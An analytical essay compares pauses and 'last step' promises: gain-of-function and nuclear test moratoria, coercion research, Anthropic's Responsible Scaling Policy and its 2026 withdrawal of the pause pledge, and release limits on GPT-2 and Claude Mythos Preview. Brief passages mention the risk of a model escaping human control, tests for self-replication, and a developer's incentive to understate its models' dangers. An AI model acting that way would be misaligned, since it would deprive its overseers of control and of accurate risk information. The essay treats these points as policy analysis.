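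In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. The pause covered work that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It followed several mistakes in government laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

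In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, leading flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such research. They did not lift it until January 2013, saying that they had explained the benefits of the work and that governments had had time to write rules. Pauses rarely run so far beyond their stated length, but even this one ended with the same experiments allowed again.

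The announcement of the federal pause in 2014 said that it would last until the government had completed a review and adopted a new policy. Nobody presented the pause as final. An advisory board and the National Academies held meetings, and a contractor estimated the risks and benefits. On 19 December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing proposals one at a time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most such research, lifted the pause that day.

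The government therefore did what it had said it would do. The pause's weaknesses were its scope and who decided what it covered. It applied to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could carry on, although the government asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause first halted 21 projects, but the NIH then exempted ten of them. The NIH also decided which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 it concluded that coronavirus work in Wuhan under a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, was not covered, provided that the charity stopped and reported if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Critics later argued that the work should have counted as gain-of-function research from the start.

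After 2017, a panel within the department reviewed the proposals in private. It approved new projects by both teams behind the ferret experiments, and the public learned of this from journalists in early 2019. The government replaced the framework with a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote new rules. The 2017 decision to lift the pause was therefore not final either. The scientific knowledge and the laboratories had survived each change, and each new administration could decide the matter again.

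### Conditions that went with keeping the promise

The table treats the two French claims separately.

| Promise | Did the promiser give up the means? | Could outsiders check? | Was much left to gain? | Was there a treaty? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1938: no more territory | No | Yes, but only once troops moved | Yes, the rest of the country | Yes, with the German guarantee put off | Broken in under six months |
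| Three powers, 1958: no tests for now | No | Large tests, yes; preparations, no | Yes, new weapon designs | No, only separate statements | Ended after almost three years |
| France, 1974: no more atmospheric tests | No, it kept the site | Yes, from fallout | Little, as underground tests replaced them | No, but a court held France bound | Kept |
| France, 1996: no more tests | Yes, it dismantled the site | Yes, apart from very small tests | Little, as simulation replaced them | Yes, ratified but not in force | Kept so far |
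| US, 2014: no funding until a new policy | No | Partly; the funder judged what counted | Yes, to the researchers | No | Lifted after three years, as announced |

Only the column on what the promiser had left to gain from breaking its word matches the outcome in every case. The promiser kept its word indefinitely in the two cases where it had little left to gain. Having a treaty doesn't match the outcomes, since France kept its 1974 promise without one and a treaty did not save Czechoslovakia. Outsiders could see German troops entering Prague, but by then they could do nothing useful about it.

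Five promises are too few to settle which condition matters most, especially since the French case of 1996 has all of them. The conditions also influence each other. France was willing to ratify a treaty and demolish its test site because it already had what it needed from testing, so these steps may have been more a result of its loss of interest than a cause of its restraint. They would start to matter on their own if French interests changed, for instance if a future government no longer trusted its simulations, but that has not happened so far.

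What was left to gain is also much easier to judge in hindsight. In 1995 the protesters had little way of knowing whether six tests would satisfy the French military, and they had plenty of reason to doubt it.

### Why weaker states resist a demand that may not be the last

Political scientists have studied last demands more systematically by looking at threats between states. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another, such as giving up land or reversing a policy, and threatened force if it refused. He excluded threats made during wars and cases where the challenger had already seized what it wanted. He included threats that now look insincere, because their targets could not have known that.

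The targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. In a simple comparison, stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones, contrary to what one would expect. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target won full compliance in 36.2 per cent of 163 episodes, compared with 59.6 per cent of the other 47. Challengers with nuclear weapons facing targets without them succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes.

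In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a state may resist a threat because it fears the next demand. Giving in would earn it a reputation for giving in, which invites more threats. A challenger can still get its way by asking for less or offering something in return, if it knows how much the target stands to lose by giving in. Sechser argues that militarily strong challengers are more likely to underestimate this loss, so they offer too little and the target fights.

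Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small state loses 10 by giving in to a demand and 25 by fighting. It gives in if it believes this demand is the last, but if it expects two more of the same size, giving in means losing 30 and it would rather fight. The challenger could prevent this by offering 6 in compensation, which reduces the loss to 24. But if the challenger thinks the small state fears only one more demand, it will estimate the loss at 20 and see no need to offer anything. The two then go to war over a demand that the challenger might sincerely have meant to be its last.

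Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union, with more than 40 times Finland's population, asked for islands, a strip of land near Leningrad and a naval base at Hanko, and offered a larger but emptier territory in exchange. The Finns refused, partly because they doubted the demands would end there, and the Soviets invaded in November. UVA Batten's commentary *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* says Stalin aimed to install a puppet government as well as take territory. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn under pacts that promised to respect their independence. The Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

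The figures from 1918 to 2001 cannot prove the theory. Sechser presents them as simple correlations, and strong states may make harder demands or win easier ones without making a threat. His later paper, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), tests finality more directly. He found that challengers succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make further challenges. Targets seem to find it easier to believe that a demand is the last when the state making it could not easily make another.

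Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the idea with an experiment. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China demanded recognition of its claim to disputed islands and promised peaceful relations in return. Some respondents read that China was militarily stronger than the United States in the region, others that it was weaker. Separately, some read that China had honoured an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, others that it had gone back to press for more. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how likely China was to challenge American forces there even if it got the islands.

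A record of restraint raised confidence in China's assurance by about a third of a point, and greater power lowered it by about a fifth of a point. Respondents who read of the good record were about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Greater power also lowered resistance overall, because it made the threat more convincing by more than it made the assurance less convincing. The effects are modest, and record and power together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how people judged the assurance. The respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, and had been told the relevant history in a sentence or two.

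Sechser argues that a target fights to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues argue instead that the target expects later demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving way. They quote Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complaining to weapons inspectors in the 1990s that his country could go from 20 to 70 per cent compliance and still have no guarantee against attack. They also describe Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly obtaining assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow its ruler. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against him, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke its assurance.

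*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, provides contrary evidence. It draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every American military mobilisation and presidential threat since 1970 that aimed to force a change. Its results call theories about reputation and assurances into question.

An AI developer has no army, and the public cannot lose a war to one, so these success rates don't apply to AI developers. The reasoning may still apply, since lawmakers asked for one more permission can also wonder what the company will request next.

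### Does a record of keeping promises help?

Daryl Press disputes that past behaviour decides whom leaders believe. In his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he compares two theories of how leaders judge an opponent's threat. They may look at whether the opponent carried out earlier threats, or at whether it now has the power to carry out this one and enough at stake to want to. Press studied records of what officials said to one another during the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin confrontations of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

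Evidence from the 1930s and the Berlin crises counts against the first theory, that backing down damages a state's credibility. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders took British and French threats seriously when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted, even though the 1930s should favour the theory because Britain and France backed down repeatedly. In 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, let the deadline pass, and then made the threat again. Press found that American and British officials took him at least as seriously in 1961, because Soviet nuclear forces had grown.

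The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes Press's remark that the same leaders who ignore their enemies' records assume that their enemies are studying theirs.

Press wrote about threats, whereas a claim of finality is an assurance, which may work differently. A threat is tested within days, when the target refuses, and satellites or spies can establish whether the troops are there. An assurance may not be tested for years, and it depends on what the speaker will want by then, which a long record might reveal better than military strength does. Cebul and colleagues found this difference in their experiment, where China's record of restraint affected belief in its assurance but not in its threat. Press studied real decisions with real stakes, but officials may not mention what they all take for granted, including an opponent's reputation. Later statistical studies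 mostly find that past behavior has some effect on credibility, especially when the same two parties meet again over a similar issue.

Applying Press's approach to assurances means asking what the promiser could still do and whether it would want to. Those questions would have led listeners to roughly the right answer in four of the five cases in the table (1938, 1958, 1974 and 1996). Relying on the promiser's record alone would have misled them in 1996, when Chirac had just broken a pause but went on to keep a harder promise. In 1938, relying on the record would have worked better than trusting the promise.

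### The promises nobody remembers

These cases can't show how often claims of a last demand or last step turn out to be true, because historians and journalists write about the broken ones. When such a promise is kept, there is no later event to report. Far fewer people know about Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's promise than about Hitler's in 1938. After unifying Germany in 1871, Bismarck called it a saturated power that wanted no more land in Europe, and he took none in his remaining 19 years in office.

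Selective memory can make most claims of a last demand or last step seem false even when most were kept. Suppose governments make 100 such claims and keep 70. If people remember half of the broken claims but only one in 20 of the kept ones, they will recall 15 broken claims and three or four kept ones. They will conclude that about four in five such claims are false, when the true figure is three in ten.

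A second bias is that people mostly claim a step or demand is their last when others have reason to expect another. In those situations another step is usually possible and tempting, so a high failure rate among the claims would partly reflect the circumstances in which they were made. Some last steps are also never announced. Britain carried out its last nuclear test in November 1991, at the American test site in Nevada, without saying it was the last. The United States suspended testing the following year, which left Britain without a place to test.

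Broken promises can also be mistaken for kept ones. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Outsiders had suspicions, but they learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. A researcher in 1985 might have counted both countries as having kept their promises.

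A proper estimate of how often these claims hold would require listing them as governments made them, before anyone knew the outcome, and then following each one for a fixed number of years. Sechser did something like the first step for threats by keeping those that looked insincere in hindsight. There is no comparable list for assurances of finality. Even a complete list could show only that a claim had not failed yet, as France's has not after 30 years, and not that it was true.

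### The trouble with comparisons to Munich

People usually cite Munich first, and historians have objected to this for decades. Anthony Eden compared Egypt's president to the dictators of the 1930s before he sent troops to Suez in 1956, and American presidents invoked the same lesson over Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. *'Appeasement' and the Current Crisis*, in Baku Dialogues, argues that the analogy now dominates Western debate about Ukraine and makes strategy worse.

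*New Perspectives on Appeasement* recounts how historians substantially revised the common view of 1938, that naive men trusted a liar whom firmness would have stopped. After Britain opened its archives for the period in the late 1960s, historians who used them paid more attention to the economic and military limits on British policy, and to what British intelligence believed about German strength. Some still judge Chamberlain harshly. But if his government was short of aircraft and allies, the lesson of 1938 is at least as much about weakness as about gullibility.

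The other objection is that Hitler was an unusual opponent. He wanted a war with Czechoslovakia and was annoyed that the settlement prevented it. Most people who call a demand their last would prefer to get what they want peacefully, and some really do want nothing more. Treating each of them as a Hitler means refusing settlements that would have held and sometimes fighting unnecessary wars. Sechser describes the same danger from the side of whoever makes the demand.

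The comparison would be especially misleading for AI developers, because Hitler's motives have no bearing on theirs. The terms of his assurance are still comparable. He offered a guarantee that depended on a condition he would judge himself, in return for a concession that removed the other side's means of resisting later. Honest people can offer terms like that too. In the 1958 moratorium, each government also judged its own conditions, and the arrangement could fail, as it did, even if no one lied at the start.

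## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause training?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models grew more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it withdrew that promise. The company published each version of the text with notes on the changes, so outsiders can trace the promise from its first wording to its withdrawal.

### The wording of 2023

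Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards required for particular capabilities. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy and that 11 others had adopted similar ones by early 2026.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels the US government uses for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of, for example, a biological weapons attack, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether an AI could copy itself and survive without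 human help. Each level required certain security measures before training could continue, and more measures before release.

Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It defined scaling as any increase in capability through more computing power or better methods, so the promise covered post-training as well as pretraining.

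Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design each test so that a model would trigger it at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

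If a model triggered a test and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could decide the test had been too cautious, but then had to write new tests and revise the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to it and executives would consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

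This is far more specific than "we will resume when it is safe". But Anthropic kept the decision for itself and named no penalty for breaking its word. It also left itself two ways out. First, its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental". The second, the only "substantial loosening" it described, was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would consult governments first.

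Anthropic wrote in a footnote that when it rated the danger of its own models, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the normal background risk. Its reason was that danger from those models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in policies like the RSP, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it also warned that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary".

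### Two years of revisions

Anthropic replaced the first version on 15 October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits to some small lapses in the first year. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, which Anthropic said nobody could yet measure with confidence.

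Version 2.0 kept the promise to pause but broadened the exception to it. In 2023, Anthropic had described loosening its rules to stop something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that under the new clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

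The policy's opening wording stayed as firm as before. At the start of version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary in March 2025 would not have learned that the promise had become easier to get out of.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by technically sophisticated employees. It argued that too few people could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much.

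The policy's next threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

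### What version 3.0 changed

The table compares the first version with the third.

| | September 2023 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic stop? | When it lacks the safeguards that a model's level requires | When it is clearly ahead and can't show that the risk is contained, or when all its close rivals are safer than it is |
| Do rivals' actions matter? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, both conditions for a delay depend on them |
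| What must it do whatever rivals do? | Follow the whole policy | Keep up its ASL-3 protections and publish its plans and risk assessments |
| What happens to the stricter safeguards for later models? | Anthropic promises to define them and put them in place | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |
| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in April with mostly clarifying changes, sets two conditions for when the company must still delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research.

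Under the first condition, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

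Suppose three companies are about to build such a model and one of them is careless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and not all of its rivals are careful, so neither condition for pausing applies and it may continue. Yet the public would most want somebody to stop when the race is close and at least one competitor is reckless. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances and that it remains free to do so, but it had that freedom before it wrote any policy.

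The stricter safeguards for later models have become recommendations for the whole industry. They include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to publish. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself. The goals include better security research and central records of all its critical development work. Anthropic describes them as public goals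 rather than hard commitments.

Outsiders could learn a good deal from these reports about models that no customer has seen. But Anthropic still does most of the checking itself. It has to get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk themselves.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In late April it strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, changed the threshold for automated research again. Anthropic now says it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Both conditions for a delay depend on that threshold, so redefining it also changed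 when Anthropic would have to stop.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's next model would carry the same. The second model adds little risk if the danger is a terrorist who will use whichever model is available. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, each model is a separate chance of disaster, and the combined risk rises to almost 10 per cent. To make up for that, Anthropic would have to substantially reduce the risk from other companies' models, through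 research or by example.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. Its test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for a single company to achieve, since the research institute RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

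The trouble with the tests was new information, which can justify changing course. Competition is harder to describe as new, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and had written in a footnote that their conduct was no excuse.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2024 he had described the industry's if-then commitments as rough first attempts, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after it had made the original promise. He published his own account on the day version 3.0 came out, saying that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He admitted that readers could easily think the company had made a commitment it could not reverse, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he stressed that it had always been able to revise the policy, and said he had never expected the RSP to produce a long voluntary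 pause.

Karnofsky argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would have required it to slow down or stop, possibly for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of this, but a company that has to slow down or stop if it finds its own models dangerous has an obvious reason to underestimate the danger. An outside assessor could have reduced that pressure without removing the promise. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but untested, and says Anthropic was still working out which organisations could do it.

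He also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would do much good. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and to encourage its rivals. He could imagine circumstances in which it would be right, but he doubted that anyone could write them down in advance. He did not believe that any frontier company would stop for long because of a policy like this one.

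Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying the details. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exit clause, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the third option, because a company that relies on the exit clause has an incentive to argue that it is adding little risk even when it is adding a lot. They still worry that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing more in return. They also wish Anthropic had committed to things it could easily do alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

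However, they were less troubled than others by the loss of the promise partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it.

### What staff told people

Critics of the change rely heavily on what Anthropic's employees had said about the promise, some of it in writing. Before the rewrite, a critic complained online that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold, and accused the critic of not having read the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as evidence that staff presented the promise as firm. Hubinger has since answered that he was describing where the lines were and never said that Anthropic wouldn't move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but someone who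 asks when a company would pause also wants to know whether the line will move.

Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, says he remembers employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding on the company. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He doesn't include Karnofsky among these employees and remembers him as more cautious. There are no public records of these conversations.

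The best support for Habryka's account comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement. He wrote that much of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Thomas had no obvious reason to concede the point if it were untrue. He also said that no version had properly explained what a "commitment" was, and that there had been no secret rules behind the public ones.

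Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn". That is hard to reconcile with the first version of the policy, which required a pause in circumstances where the third version lets the company continue.

### A broken promise or an exit clause?

Anthropic ended its promise to pause by using its general power to amend the policy, which formally had allowed this from the first day. The board approved the new text and the company published it, as the rules required. Anthropic did not use the 2023 emergency clause or the wider 2024 one, both written for dangerous competitors. Either would have required it to point to a particular actor and acknowledge how serious the danger had become.

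Anthropic's power to amend its policy can't settle whether it broke a promise, because that power would excuse every possible change. If it did settle the question, Anthropic would have promised in 2023 only to tell the public before it did something else. Readers had good reason to think it had promised more. Anthropic had told them to expect mostly incremental changes, and it had described one kind of large loosening, for an extreme emergency. A reasonable reader would conclude that ordinary commercial competition was not enough to justify a large loosening. By that standard, Anthropic abandoned a promise, even though it followed its own procedure.

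None of this shows that Anthropic was lying when it made the promise. The company spent money and effort on meeting ASL-3, and Karnofsky credits the RSP with making it build stronger defences against misuse. But Thomas dates the first widely accessible internal discussion of something like version 3 to January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it in February. In March, Anthropic published version 2.1, which had a "public commitment not to train or deploy" in its opening lines. Nobody has shown that the leadership had already decided to drop the promise, and companies discuss many ideas that they never adopt. Still, for about a year the published promise was firmer than the one some of the people working on the policy wanted to keep.

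People disagree about how much it matters that others relied on the stronger reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepts that the RSP played some part in recruitment but disputes that it made regulation less likely. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. General claims of this kind are much easier to find than named cases.

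People's reliance on the promise affects how much blame Anthropic deserves. A careful reader could have found the amendment clause and trusted the promise less. But Anthropic was in a better position than any reader to know how firm the promise was, and it gained goodwill from people who thought it was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund, who mostly defend the new policy, also say the company failed to correct the impression it had given.

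The dispute has exposed a weakness in using reputation to enforce such promises. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should face consequences for going back on its word, but says almost nobody wants it to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building stronger models, but he calls the old RSP unworkable and thinks dropping it was right. So Anthropic's critics were ready to condemn it for breaking the promise without insisting that Anthropic keep it. One reason Karnofsky gives for avoiding rigid commitments is that people treated the RSP as sacred. If other companies draw the same lesson, they will promise less.

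Mowshowitz now sees "no commitments, only statements of intent" in Anthropic's policy. He also wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt the company. Its November 2026 decision to delay a pretraining run could become such a case, depending on how long the delay lasts and how much it hurts the company.

### The older dispute about the frontier

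Some critics had heard an earlier assurance from Anthropic that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz recalls that many people told him this in different words, and that he believed it. Ruben Bloom remembers employees telling him in 2022 that there was less reason to worry about Anthropic because it had committed to this.

The evidence for this promise is much weaker than for the RSP. Habryka himself says that most of it is private. The philosopher Robert Long also thinks that Anthropic gave the impression of a promise and benefited from it, but he says that its official position did not strictly imply one. Thomas confirms that there was "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" and thinks that it mattered more for recruitment than the RSP did, but he does not say who promised what. Several people remember similar conversations, which is some evidence, but they were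 recalling them years later and already felt let down.

In the first RSP, Anthropic wrote that it did not aim to prohibit the development of more capable models and wanted to make their use safe, so the document could not be read as a promise to stay behind the frontier. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model and its programming tool, Claude Code, to be very clearly at the frontier. Habryka recalls that when he challenged employees about the older assurance that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, they told him he should hold the company to the RSP because it was an explicit commitment, unlike any vague statement about the frontier.

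## How long have limits on releasing a model lasted?

Anthropic's promise to pause was mainly about training. Developers have also limited the release of finished models they judged too dangerous for the public, either by withholding them or by selling them with some functions blocked. Two such limits have ended in general release. Measured from first announcement, OpenAI's 2019 limit on GPT-2 lasted almost nine months, and Anthropic's 2026 limit on Claude Mythos Preview lasted nine weeks. The Mythos limit lasted about three and a half months if counted from the day Anthropic's staff began using the model.

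### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. "We are not releasing the trained model," OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and promised only to discuss it again in six months. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement.

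OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The table gives their size in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 120 million | Some other researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | About 350 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
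| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI had hoped that research, including work on detecting machine-written text, would give it the confidence to publish larger models. In August, it estimated that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. But in November, its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

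Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item. By the time OpenAI published the full version on 5 November (Synced, 2019), other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it was simply continuing its staged release, as a test case for others, but it had acknowledged in May that replication was influencing its decisions. The limit therefore ended more because rivals had caught up and the feared harm had not appeared than because safeguards had arrived.

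One of OpenAI's arguments for releasing the full model shows how a limit can weaken in stages. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase since August made it more inclined to release the full model. The increase since May was more than four times as large, but by November the August version was already public and had become the baseline for comparison.

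The stages gave OpenAI nine months to look for misuse, and it found little. With hindsight the full model was fairly harmless, but nobody could have been sure of that in February.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model to exploit flaws like these, so it gave access only to about 50 organisations that could use it to find and repair them.

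Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". In the same sentence, it said it eventually wanted customers to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". Anthropic first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these on a less risky model. The full sentence showed that the limit was temporary, but the limit had no end date and Anthropic would decide when the safeguards were good enough.

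No published rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in its *System Card* (2026), the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it gave up sales that its policy would have allowed. It also meant that the policy did not specify when the limit should end.

Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

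A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, describing it as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". When a customer asks about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic gave vetted users the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

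Anthropic kept the literal terms of its promise. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal website mythos.one, Mythos Preview remained open only to Project Glasswing partners even after an updated public model, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September. But someone who worried in April about the public getting a model of that class had only nine weeks of reassurance. The promise covered one named model, so Anthropic could release a similar one under another name without breaking it.

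Anthropic attributes the end of this limit to safeguards, and the filters on Fable 5 support that explanation. Pressure from rivals is another possible explanation, but Anthropic's statement that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting security flaws came in October, four months after Fable 5's release. Other pressures may have affected the timing. By Tech Trenches' dates, Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing eight days before it launched Fable 5. Some observers also suspected in April that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve such a large model cheaply, which would have given it a second reason to wait.

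Neither point shows that the stated reason was false. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz believed Anthropic about the danger because it had demonstrated many of the flaws and had persuaded the world's largest technology and security firms to take part. He argued that a false alarm would quickly have backfired. This is good evidence of the danger in April, but it doesn't help us judge whether the safeguards were adequate in June.

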